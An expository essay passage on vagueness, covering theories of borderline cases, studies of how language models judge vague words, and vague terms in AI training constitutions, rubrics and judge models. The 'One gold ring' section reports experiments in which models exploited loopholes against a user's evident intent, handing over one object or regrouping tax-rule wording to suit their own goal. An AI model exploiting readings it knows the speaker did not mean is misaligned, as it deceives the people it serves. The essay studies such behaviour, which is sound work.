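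A related mistake is to aim at the word instead of what it describes. Williams distinguishes wanting Harry to be bald from wanting the sentence "Harry is bald" to be true. The first requires doing something to Harry's head, but the second could be achieved by changing the meaning of "bald". If the heating system's goal is for the homeowner to call the house comfortably warm, it could succeed by getting her used to 17 °C.

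### Is a programmed goal always precise?

A programmer may object that machines can't have vague goals. Whatever the homeowner says, the system runs a program that computes a definite result for every setting. On this view, the only vagueness is in how well our description matches the program.

The objection is right about the program. A system that maximises the minimum gives B a score of exactly 0.6, and there is no borderline case of 0.6. But the homeowner's instruction was vague, and the programmer chose to maximise the minimum from among many precise goals that fit it equally well. Under another of those goals, the house would be at 18 °C or 21 °C. Nothing she said or meant makes one of these programs the correct one, so the programmer didn't discover what her instruction required but decided it for her, as she would decide what "child" means on her form if she announced that it covers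 anyone under eighteen.

A program can also be precise without containing a single ranking. It can store the whole range of acceptable rates, discard any setting that is worse than another at every rate, and report that the rest are unranked. A system with a fixed rate of 3.1 kWh per degree will choose C, while one that stores the range can detect that her instruction doesn't decide between A and C and leave the choice to her.

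The range has sharp ends, and the homeowner could fairly ask why it stops at 5 kWh per degree and not 5.1. This is higher-order vagueness again, which storing a range doesn't remove. But the exact ends often matter less than the exact value of a single rate would. The rankings among A, B and C reverse only at 2.5, 3 and 4 kWh per degree, so extending the range to 5.1 changes none of the verdicts. With a single fixed rate, an equal change from 2.95 to 3.05 makes the house three degrees warmer.

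## How language models judge borderline cases

A programmer who builds a fuzzy heating controller has to set the temperatures that define vague terms such as "comfortably warm". A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learns these terms from a huge amount of text written by people. We might therefore be able to use its answers about borderline cases to work out which account of vagueness describes it best, but only if we know what those answers measure.

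A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose someone tells a model that a living room is at 18.4 °C, asks whether the room is comfortably warm, and allows only "yes" or "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. A program that picks words at random with these probabilities will answer "yes" about six times out of ten. One that always picks the most probable word will answer "yes" every time, so readers can't tell from its answers that "no" had a probability of 0.4.

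### What a probability of 0.6 could measure

The 0.6 could be a degree of belief, which would mean the model lacks some information. It could reflect how people use the phrase, if about six in ten would call such a room comfortably warm. It could also be a judgement that the room is comfortably warm to degree 0.6.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text. The model scores best if its probabilities match how often each word actually follows, so this stage encourages it to reflect the spread of usage. Later, developers reward answers that people or other programs rate highly. If "yes" always earns a slightly higher rating than "no", this training pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, however divided people are.

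A few tests could separate the three readings.

| Test | Ignorance of the facts | Spread of usage | Graded judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State every relevant fact | The probability moves close to 0 or 1 | It matches the share of people who would say "yes" | It stays near 0.6 |
| Ask repeatedly for a rating from 0 to 100 | The ratings are scattered guesses | They vary as much as people's ratings do | They cluster around 60 |
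| Ask about "warm and not warm" | Close to 0 | The share of people who accept it | 0.4 under the minimum rule |

The ignorance that epistemicists describe would remain after the first test, because the missing fact is where the line lies. The third test is more useful for this kind of ignorance. We could also adapt the example of Ethel's height from *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*. We would tell a model either that Ethel is borderline short or that nobody knows whether she is short, then ask how tall she probably is. A model that treats the two statements alike would give the same range of heights in both cases.

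Developers can also train a model so that its probabilities follow the spread of usage. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends training models on all the labels that people gave to each example, instead of only the most popular one. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that this brings a model's confidence closer to human uncertainty, and that converting the labels to a majority verdict weakens the match. A model that matches human disagreement well may therefore do so only because developers trained it to. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* also calls this disagreement "epistemic uncertainty", but two people who disagree about a room at 18.4 °C needn't be missing any information.

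In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) tried to separate vagueness from ignorance by asking language models to score sentences from 0 to 1 for truth, falsity and indeterminacy. They told the models that the scores didn't have to add up to 1. They used four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

| Sentence | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity |
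|---|---|---|---|
| John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The models clearly treated the two sentences differently, which is some evidence against reading every middling probability as ignorance. The evidence is weak because each row averages 20 answers about a single sentence, the sentence about John is an argument rather than a plain description, and the instructions defined indeterminacy broadly enough to cover both unknown and undetermined truth values.

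Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's main result is that the three scores added up to more than 1 in 66% of answers, across five kinds of sentence. This is lower than chance, because three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 five times out of six, or 83% of the time. They consider 66% high because they think the chance rate is 50%.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, tested whether language models recognise truth-value gaps, using sentences about groups. If three of five patients improved, neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" seems true. Linguists often say that both sentences fall into a gap, whereas "all the patients improved" is false.

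The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with 10 test items each. They gave the 1,000 items to seven models with downloadable weights, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The models were released in 2023 or 2024 and are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They had to answer each item "True", "False" or "Neither". The table shows their average results for mixed groups when they were given no extra guidance.

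| Sentence about a mixed group | Expected answer | How often the models gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The hearts were red | Neither | 40% |
| The hearts weren't red | Neither | 8% |
| All the hearts were red | False | Over 99% |
| Not all the hearts were red | True | Over 99% |

The models hardly ever made a mistake about "all" and "not all", so they could interpret the scenarios. But on average they answered "Neither" to both of the first two sentences in only 5% of scenarios, and the best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. Four of the seven models most often called both sentences false.

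Extra guidance had erratic effects. When the researchers added the rule about gaps to the instructions, the model Yi-1.5 recognised both gaps in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%. The same rule made Llama 3.1 call both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. When asked to reason step by step, every model recognised both gaps in 3% of scenarios or fewer. In 92% of the explanations for calling "the hearts were red" false, the model had restated the sentence with a word such as "all". The instructions for reasoning mentioned "all", "some" and "none", which may have encouraged this.

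These answers fit two-valued logic better than supervaluation. If "the hearts were red" means all were red, and "the hearts weren't red" means none were, both sentences are false of a mixed group. But the instructions also told each model to act as a "strict logician", and a person in that role might well read "the hearts" as "all the hearts". Nakshbandi and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the usual training examples for this kind of task, the third label means the text leaves the answer open, and here the text gives every relevant fact.

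The comparison with humans is also indirect. In an earlier experiment that allowed only "true" or "false", 23 of 25 adults rejected both kinds of sentence, and the models would have rejected both in 61% to 97% of scenarios. Other experiments found that adults often call such sentences neither completely true nor completely false. A direct comparison would measure how often people choose "Neither" when given exactly the same instructions as the models.

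#### What the answers might hide

Nakshbandi and colleagues studied answers and written explanations, not the models' internal states, so their results don't settle whether a model has a third status that doesn't show in its answers. Such a status could easily go unseen because the researchers had each model always pick its most probable word. A model that gave "False" a probability of 0.5 and "Neither" 0.45 would have answered "False" every time. Recording the probabilities of all three answers would be an easy first check.

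A more thorough check would use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the numbers inside a model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes for "true", "false" and "neither", but a statement counts as "neither" when the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. This label therefore captures ignorance, which is not what makes a sentence about three red hearts out of five borderline. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) used internal states to model what share of people would call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, which is closer to measuring how usage varies between people.

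A probe for truth-value gaps could also distinguish mixed groups from uniform ones just by detecting how many hearts were red. To rule this out, researchers could compare its results for "the hearts were red" and "all the hearts were red" with the same mixed group. The number of red hearts is the same for both sentences, but only the first should have a truth-value gap.

#### Why this is not quite vagueness

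Supervaluation can treat "the patients improved" much like a vague sentence. Suppose "the patients" can mean either "all the patients" or "some of the patients". If three of five improved, the sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second, so it is neither true nor false overall. On the simplest account of plurals, this happens whenever at least one patient improved and at least one did not. But "comfortably warm" has a range of possible boundaries, and it is unclear where its borderline cases begin.

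In practice, people often say "the patients improved" even if one patient in a large group didn't, and it is vague how many exceptions they will tolerate. The models showed some of this tolerance, accepting the positive sentence in 25% of cases when all but one member fitted it, compared with 9% for evenly divided groups and 6% when only one member fitted. A model could therefore fail to recognise the gap and still have learned something about the vagueness around it.

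### "Many", "most" and "recently"

Words for quantities are easier to test because researchers can count the objects. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "there are many apples in the image". Each of the 1,089 pictures showed between 2 and 100 objects of the named kind. As the number of objects rose, people's average ratings rose for "many" and "a lot of" and fell for "few", "a few" and, less steeply, "some".

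The researchers then tested five models from 2023 and 2024 that accept images. They first measured the probability each model assigned to each statement as a description of the picture. For the best model, LLaVA-OneVision, these probabilities had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings for "many" but only 0.22 for "some". For InstructBLIP, the correlations were close to 0.

When the researchers asked the models to rate the same statements from 0 to 100, most ratings were at or near the ends of the scale. The two LLaVA models accepted "some" for any number of objects, as if it meant "at least some". The graded probabilities these models gave to words fit the spread of usage moderately well, but their ratings look more like two-valued judgements.

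The probability of a statement also doesn't measure how true it is. "There are some apples" is true of a picture of 90 apples, but few people would describe it that way. Wong and colleagues suggest that later training may explain the mismatch between the probabilities and the ratings. Llama 3.3, a larger model from 2024, also gave more extreme ratings than people in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026). Its average ratings of ability were 1.41 for sentences with "even" and 5.00 for sentences with "only", compared with 2.07 and 4.31 for people.

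Models might also misuse "many" because they miscount. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They asked 240 people and five models from 2024 and 2025 to give the best word for each picture of black squares and white circles, and to estimate the percentage of squares. The experiment covered six languages.

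The two models trained to reason at length, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated percentages well but used words like "most" and "many" differently from people. People most often chose "most" when they thought 91% to 100% of the shapes were squares, while these models most often chose it somewhere between 51% and 70%. The middle half of people's uses of "many" came at estimates of 40% to 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for the models. Miscounting can't explain these differences, because the comparison uses each respondent's own estimate.

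This counts against the idea that a model's choice of words copies the spread of human usage, but it doesn't support the idea that truth comes in degrees. "Most" has a fairly sharp boundary at one half, so "most of the shapes are squares" is true at 60% as well as at 95%. People probably saved the word for high percentages because "all" wasn't an option and "many" was available for the middle. The models' choices were arguably closer to the textbook definition, though GPT-4o broke it, since half of its uses of "most" fell between 40% and 70%.

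#### Scoring an answer about "a long time ago"

Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *TRAVELER*, tested four models from early 2024, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, on questions such as "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen a long time ago?" The models had to consult a list of 5 to 100 dated household events. To score the answers, the researchers asked 50 people per type of event how well "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" fitted different lengths of time since the event. The models scored between 75% and 92% on questions with exact dates, but between 26% and 45% on questions with vague expressions.

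Much of the apparently large gap may come from the scoring. When people rated whether a risotto eaten a week ago was eaten "a long time ago", their median rating was 0.75, so "yes" scored 0.75, "no" scored 0.25, and no answer could get full marks. Longer lists also lowered the scores, by 34 percentage points for GPT-4, so part of the difficulty was finding the right events.

The scoring also assumes a particular view of vagueness, perhaps unintentionally. It treats graded ratings as probabilities and multiple matching events as independent. Suppose Tom ate risotto twice on the same evening a week ago, and each meal has a rating of 0.75 for being "a long time ago". The formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.94, that at least one of the meals was a long time ago. But any cutoff that excludes one meal also excludes the other, so a threshold model gives 0.75, as does the fuzzy maximum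 rule. A language model that used "a long time ago" consistently would therefore get the wrong score.

Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, explicitly adopt epistemicism about expressions like "just". They fitted smooth curves to 16,800 human ratings, with one set of numbers for each expression and another for each event, because "just" covers a longer time for a birthday than for brushing one's teeth. A fuzzy logician could use the same curves as membership functions, so ratings of single expressions can't decide between epistemicism and fuzzy logic.

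### Adjectives, and the experiments that are missing

The best results for scales such as hot and cold come from *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which uses a party game. A player sees a clue such as "early winter" and guesses where it belongs on a scale from 0 (hot) to 100 (cold). Human guesses for that clue averaged 76.3. The researchers collected 40 guesses for each of 100 clues and ran the same task on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the best model in each family, the average guesses typically correlated with the human averages at above 0.9. Larger models did better than smaller ones, so the failures of small models on plurals may not appear in large ones.

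However, the models' guesses varied less than people's. If a model's probabilities copied the spread of usage, its guesses should have varied as much as those of 40 people. The narrower range fits a single graded judgement better, although later training that favours one standard answer could have the same effect. A guess of 76 is also a position on a scale, not a degree of truth, since someone could place early winter at 76 and still think that "cold" has a sharp boundary.

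Words for probability show a similar pattern. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models to put numbers on eleven expressions. Their answers followed human averages but tended to be higher, and they varied most for "possible". The human averages come from much older surveys, so people's use of the words may have changed since.

Nobody seems to have published the most informative experiments on recent models. In one, researchers would repeat the police line-up study, asking a model about "tall", "not tall", "tall and not tall" and "neither" in separate conversations and recording the probability of "yes". For a borderline man, a model that followed the laws of probability would give "tall and not tall" a probability of 0, while one that followed the minimum rule would give it a higher value. A model that copied human usage might give it almost any value, since people's acceptance of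 such sentences varied widely between studies. Researchers would need new words and pictures, because a recent model's training data probably includes descriptions of the original experiments, and the model might repeat their results.

A sorites series would be just as easy to run. Researchers could ask about a room at each temperature from 20 °C down to 16 °C, once in separate conversations and once in a single long one. In separate conversations, a gradual fall in the probability of "yes" would be equally consistent with fuzzy logic, a threshold in an unknown place, and the spread of usage. To distinguish these, they could add a compound question about two rooms, such as whether the room at 18 °C is comfortably warm and the one at 19 °C is not. A threshold model gives this a probability of 0, but fuzzy logic's minimum rule makes it partly true. In the long conversation, the model's earlier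 answers would be part of the text it was continuing. If it kept answering "yes" at temperatures where it said "no" in separate conversations, it would show the same pressure towards consistency that Halpern and Williams describe in people.

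## Vague words in the rules and scores given to AI systems

A language model's verdict on a borderline case matters more when developers use it to train another model. The ratings used to reward a model's replies in training are often based on a written description of a good reply. These descriptions use ordinary words such as "harmful", "fair" and "appropriate", so a person or a model has to decide what score to give each borderline case.

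### Where the vague words come in

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. Its researchers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model drafts replies to potentially harmful requests, a second copy criticises each draft against one randomly chosen principle, and the first copy revises the draft. After training on the revisions, the model writes pairs of replies, and a judge model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. Further training rewards the kind of reply that the judge picks.

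Under one early principle, the better reply is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Under another, it is whichever is "less risky for humanity in the long run". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that a model told to minimise harm could count only physical harm, or also include emotional harm and damage to reputations. It might also switch unpredictably between these readings.

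OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) tells readers to use the Spec's preamble when it is unclear how the rest applies. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for "foreseeable consequences". A new subsection explains how models should use conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. OpenAI therefore relies on intent and context, as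 well as definitions, to settle what vague words mean.

Human raters get similar words, sometimes without any definition. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Prescriptive instructions define the terms in detail, and researchers treat any remaining disagreement as error. Descriptive instructions leave the terms open, and disagreement is part of what researchers want to learn. Google defined safety in detail in the instructions for its LaMDA chatbot but still told raters to use their common sense. Researchers on an early Anthropic project took the descriptive approach, writing, "We do not define what 'harmful' means".

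Developers also give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring replies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes one that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias. The judge has to decide what counts as "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", and political traditions differ on all three.

### When 60 raters out of 100 say "harmful"

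Suppose 100 people read a chatbot's reply about mixing cleaning products, and 60 call it "harmful". To turn this into a training signal, a trainer could treat the 60% as a probability, a degree of truth, or a split among precisifications.

If the reply is either harmful or not, and raters sometimes misjudge which, the trainer shouldn't record 0.6 when 60 of 100 raters call it harmful. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, and harmful and harmless replies are equally common. Then the votes favour "harmful" by (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and the trainer should be almost certain that the reply is harmful. The 0.6 is only the probability that another rater would say "harmful". But if raters disagree because they draw the line in different places, their errors aren't independent. Polling 10,000 more people would then give a more exact estimate of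 the 60% without making it any clearer whether the reply is harmful.

A trainer could instead be uncertain which meaning of "harmful" the company intended, and assign a probability of 0.6 that the intended meaning covers this reply. She should then weight how bad each mistake would be by its probability. Blocking the reply is better if allowing a harmful reply would be more than two thirds as bad as refusing needlessly, because 0.6 times the first harm then exceeds 0.4 times the second. She should also ask whoever wrote the rule what they meant, because the answer could change her decision.

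Someone who believes in degrees of truth would record 0.6 as the label and apply 60% of the full penalty. This suits "harmful" better than many other vague words, since harm comes in amounts. But the share of raters who say "harmful" doesn't measure how much harm there is. All 100 might agree that one reply is slightly harmful, while 60 call another reply disastrous and 40 see nothing wrong with it. The first reply would get 1 and the second 0.6. A trainer who wants the penalty to depend on severity needs to ask raters how harmful each reply is.

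A supervaluationist treats each competent rater's standard as one acceptable way to sharpen "harmful". Because the raters disagree, the claim that this reply is harmful is, on this view, neither true nor false. The trainer shouldn't use the reply as an example of a harmful or a harmless one, and should find out what separates the two groups. Perhaps the 60 count frightening replies as harmful and the 40 count only replies that could lead to injury. The company would then have to choose between those standards, and a label of 1 or 0.6 wouldn't show that it had this choice to make.

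Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, provide a way to separate disagreement from indecision. They ask each rater whether a policy permits a certain case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who says the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it gets the value 1, one who says the reverse gets 0, and one who gives the same answer to both questions gets 0.5. If the average over all raters is *x*, the policy's ambiguity for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when all raters firmly agree and 1 when *x* is 0.5.

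A trainer could ask the same pair of questions about "harmful" and "not harmful". Two very different groups of raters can both produce an average of 0.6 and a total score of 0.96.

| Raters | Indecision within raters | Disagreement between raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sure it is harmful, 40 sure it isn't | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 20 sure it is harmful, 80 undecided | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The first group needs somebody to choose between two standards. Hardly anyone in the second group has a firm standard, so forcing those raters to answer "yes" or "no" would mostly add noise.

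### Optimising hard against the number

A small mistake in a score may not matter if people use the score only to compare a few replies. But training a model to get the highest score can teach it to regularly give replies that the mistake overrates.

Suppose the chatbot can describe cleaning products at any level of detail from 0 to 100. Each unit of detail is worth one point to the user, and at detail level *d*, *d*% of raters call the reply harmful. The trainer either subtracts a penalty for harm or forbids some replies.

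| How the trainer treats the share of raters | Highest-scoring detail | Raters who call that reply harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 200 points if more than half say "harmful" | 50 | 50% |
| Penalty of 0.9 points for each per cent | 100 | 100% |
| Penalty of 1.1 points for each per cent | 0 | 0% |
| Forbid replies that any rater calls harmful | 0 | 0% |
| Forbid only replies that all raters call harmful | 99 | 99% |

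Majority labels push the chatbot to the threshold where half the raters object to what it writes. Penalising harm by degree removes that threshold, but in this example a small change in the penalty takes the chatbot from useless to harmful by everyone's standard. The expected-cost calculation has the same problem because it uses the same arithmetic. If each extra unit of detail is worth less than the one before, the best reply usually lies between these extremes and changes gradually with the penalty. Forbidding whatever is harmful on even one reading of the word is safe, but the chatbot then tells the user nothing.

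Trainers can't poll 100 people about every reply, so they use another model to predict the ratings. Suppose 60% of raters would call each of 1,000 candidate replies harmful, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest prediction will typically be about 44%, so that reply passes the majority test even though 60% of raters would call it harmful. With a million candidates, the lowest prediction would be about 36%. None of the three readings prevents this, because the problem comes from selecting replies whose predictions are too low, not from the vagueness of "harmful".

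#### One gold ring

A model with a reason to prefer one reading of its instructions may choose it even when it can tell that the speaker meant something else. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) gave the user a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. It gave no more when it had 10,000 objects than when it had 10, or when the objects were cheap. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while the Qwen models generally gave away more than one object.

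Another experiment used tax rules of the form "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". The rule applies to an unmarried donor living outside Texas if "lives in Texas and is married" is grouped as a unit, but not if "is married or has donated" is. One grouping led to a 30% tax rate and the other to a 10% rate. The researchers also tested each rule with the rates swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain nothing on average. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models that tended to change the grouping to suit their goal.

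The researchers gave the models these conflicting goals, so the experiments don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The experiments also tested ambiguity and implied meaning rather than vagueness. For example, "some" literally means "at least one", and a request for some rings only suggests that the speaker wants more than one. A vague word like "harmful" has more possible readings, but it is harder to prove that a model has chosen a convenient one.

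### Judges that settle the question silently

Judge models must also apply one reading of a vague rule, often without anyone noticing. He et al. adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and asked five openly available models whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including one requiring replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%.

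The disagreement is less serious than these figures suggest. If five judges each independently gave the usual verdict 87% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in about half of all cases. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a rule was relevant, since it is unclear how a rule about humanity's benefit applies to, say, a request for a pancake recipe. Also, Anthropic's original rules were for choosing which of two replies fitted a principle better, but the researchers turned them into requirements that a single reply either met or failed. It is often easy to tell which of two replies is more polite even if neither is clearly polite.

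Comparisons don't remove the problem, though. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used three datasets of people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. They had models propose principles to explain the choices, then applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a judge model read the whole list and picked a reply. In the other, a model voted on each principle separately and the majority won. The two methods agreed on 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The list didn't specify what to do when principles conflict, so neither method misapplied it.

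When two different models both thought a principle was relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% for two sets of votes from the same model. The disagreement rate within a single model (19%) was therefore about 70% of the rate between models (27%). This suggests that the disagreement comes more from models giving inconsistent verdicts than from stable differences in how they interpret the principles.

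Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model silently giving one answer where a term has several legitimate readings, which bypasses the discussion that people would normally have. Their use of "ambiguity" also covers vagueness. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case, but a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show that. Courts and school boards also settle borderline cases, but usually someone identifiable makes the decision and gives reasons that others can challenge. A model can apply its reading to millions of cases with no identifiable decision-maker and no stated reasons.

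On this view, disagreement between judge models is useful information about a rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find agreement more troubling than disagreement, because five models that share a contestable view of "humanity's benefit" would make it look like the only possible one. This is a good objection to treating consistency as the goal. But their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models hide a real choice or how much harm follows. A trainer also needs some signal eventually, and the choice of signal is easier to defend if people can see who made it and which readings of the rule it excluded.

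### Remedies, tested and untested

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reword the rule | He and colleagues cut disagreement sharply for five rules |
| Prescribe a method of interpretation | He and colleagues usually reduced disagreement, by amounts that depended on the rule |
| Refine rules with examples | Clifford and colleagues raised agreement between two methods from 73% to 78% |
| Act only where all readings agree | A proposal, with one content moderation system as a model |
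| Ask, or show several readings | A proposal |
| Leave room for judgment | OpenAI has adopted it, but its models don't yet fully comply |

#### Sharper wording and rules of interpretation

He and colleagues used one model to reword rules and another to judge the results under 12 interpretive strategies, adapted from the methods judges use to read statutes. One strategy is to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another is to read it broadly, by its purpose. The researchers measured disagreement among the 12 sets of verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, using 5,000 new conversations.

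| Original requirement | Disagreement | Reworded requirement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

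The new wording achieves these large reductions without defining the vague words more sharply. A pancake recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either, so the new wording makes irrelevant conversations easy to judge. The new wording also asks for less. The new rule about humanity still contains "risks" and "harm", and the judge may have become consistent just by giving nearly every ordinary conversation the same verdict. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

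They also left the wording alone and told their panel of five models to follow one of the interpretive strategies, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement among the models. For all five rules, disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models were given no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, the models leaned towards broad readings, so a developer who doesn't choose a strategy will tend to get broad readings by default.

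Rules that need repair are hard to identify. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies and had 30 people, balanced by political party, apply each one to 20 real campus controversies. When a model directly rated how ambiguous each policy was, its ratings had little relation to how much people disagreed. Using a model to simulate 30 different raters, each judging concrete cases, predicted disagreement better, with a rank correlation of 0.48. That may be good enough to find the worst rules in a long list, but it can't replace asking people.

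#### Worked examples

An example helps most if it comes from the disputed range. In the cleaning-products case, each rater draws the line between acceptable and harmful somewhere from 0 to 100 units of detail. Telling the raters that a reply with 95 units is harmful corrects only the 5% who would have allowed it, while telling them that a reply with 60 units is acceptable corrects the 60% who would have objected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

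Clifford and colleagues tested a related method, in which they discarded weak principles and rewrote mediocre ones using cases where those principles had succeeded or failed. This raised agreement between the two ways of applying a list from 73% to 78%, but the judge model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose by only about one percentage point. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, but don't test, going further by asking a judge whether a new case is more like a permitted example or a prohibited one, as a common-law court might.

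#### Unanimity and questions

Requiring an action to be acceptable on every reading would have prevented the trick with "some". Two rings satisfy both "at least one" and "more than one", so the model would have had to give only one extra ring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system built on a similar idea. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the people who wrote the policy.

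The system would need many human reviewers. If it sent a conversation to a person whenever the five models used by He and colleagues disagreed, it would send more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. It would also miss any borderline case on which the models happened to agree. Requiring unanimity is therefore more practical for a few serious prohibitions than for a whole constitution.

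Asking the user takes less work when the answer depends on what one person wants. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose training models to detect questions with several readings and respond with either a clarifying question or the alternatives side by side. But asking wouldn't have helped with the rings, because the user's aim was already clear. And one user can't decide what "harmful" should mean when the reply could affect other people.

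#### Leaving the word vague

OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in October 2026 and now relies more on models' judgment. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news article on the change, reports that the company admits its current models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec.

People who write laws often defend vague words because they can't foresee every case. A vague rule can adapt to new technology, and it lets people who agree on a general aim postpone arguments about details. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite evidence that removing some road markings can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers who are less sure of the rules pay more attention to one another.

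Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, examined nine arguments that vagueness is useful and found none of them conclusive. In most of them, the benefit comes from some other property of vague words, such as generality. Because "vehicle" is a general word, a ban on "vehicles" in a park can cover machines that nobody has invented yet. A ban on "powered machines over 50 kilograms" would cover them too, with far fewer borderline cases. Using precise words also doesn't require constant measurement, since most cases are far from the line and measuring can settle the close ones.

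Lanius was writing about ordinary conversation, and someone drafting a rule has a further reason to be vague. A drafter who doesn't yet know where the line should go can leave the decision to whoever sees the case. This makes sense if that person is better informed and has to answer for the decision, as a court judge does, but less sense if a judge model decides in a second and nobody reads its reasons. The argument that vagueness deters people is also weaker for AI. A driver who is unsure of the speed limit may slow down, but a model in training gets so many scores that it can learn where the penalty begins.

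Dong and colleagues found no evidence that vague statements bring people together. In four online public consultations, more ambiguous proposals didn't attract more support from both main opinion groups. In a British experiment, an AI system wrote statements for groups that started out divided. The more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while opposition hardly changed. These are correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters. The findings also concern what the public will endorse, so a vague clause could still help a committee finish a document.

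Lanius finds only his tenth argument promising, which is that vagueness is useful to anyone who wants to lead other people down a slippery slope. This gives rule-writers little reassurance, because a chatbot's user could do the same by asking for slightly more detail each time and pointing out that the last reply was acceptable and the next is barely different. A fixed limit would stop this at an arbitrary point. A chatbot guided only by the word "harmful" needs some other way to decide when to stop, such as comparing each reply with the first one instead of the last.
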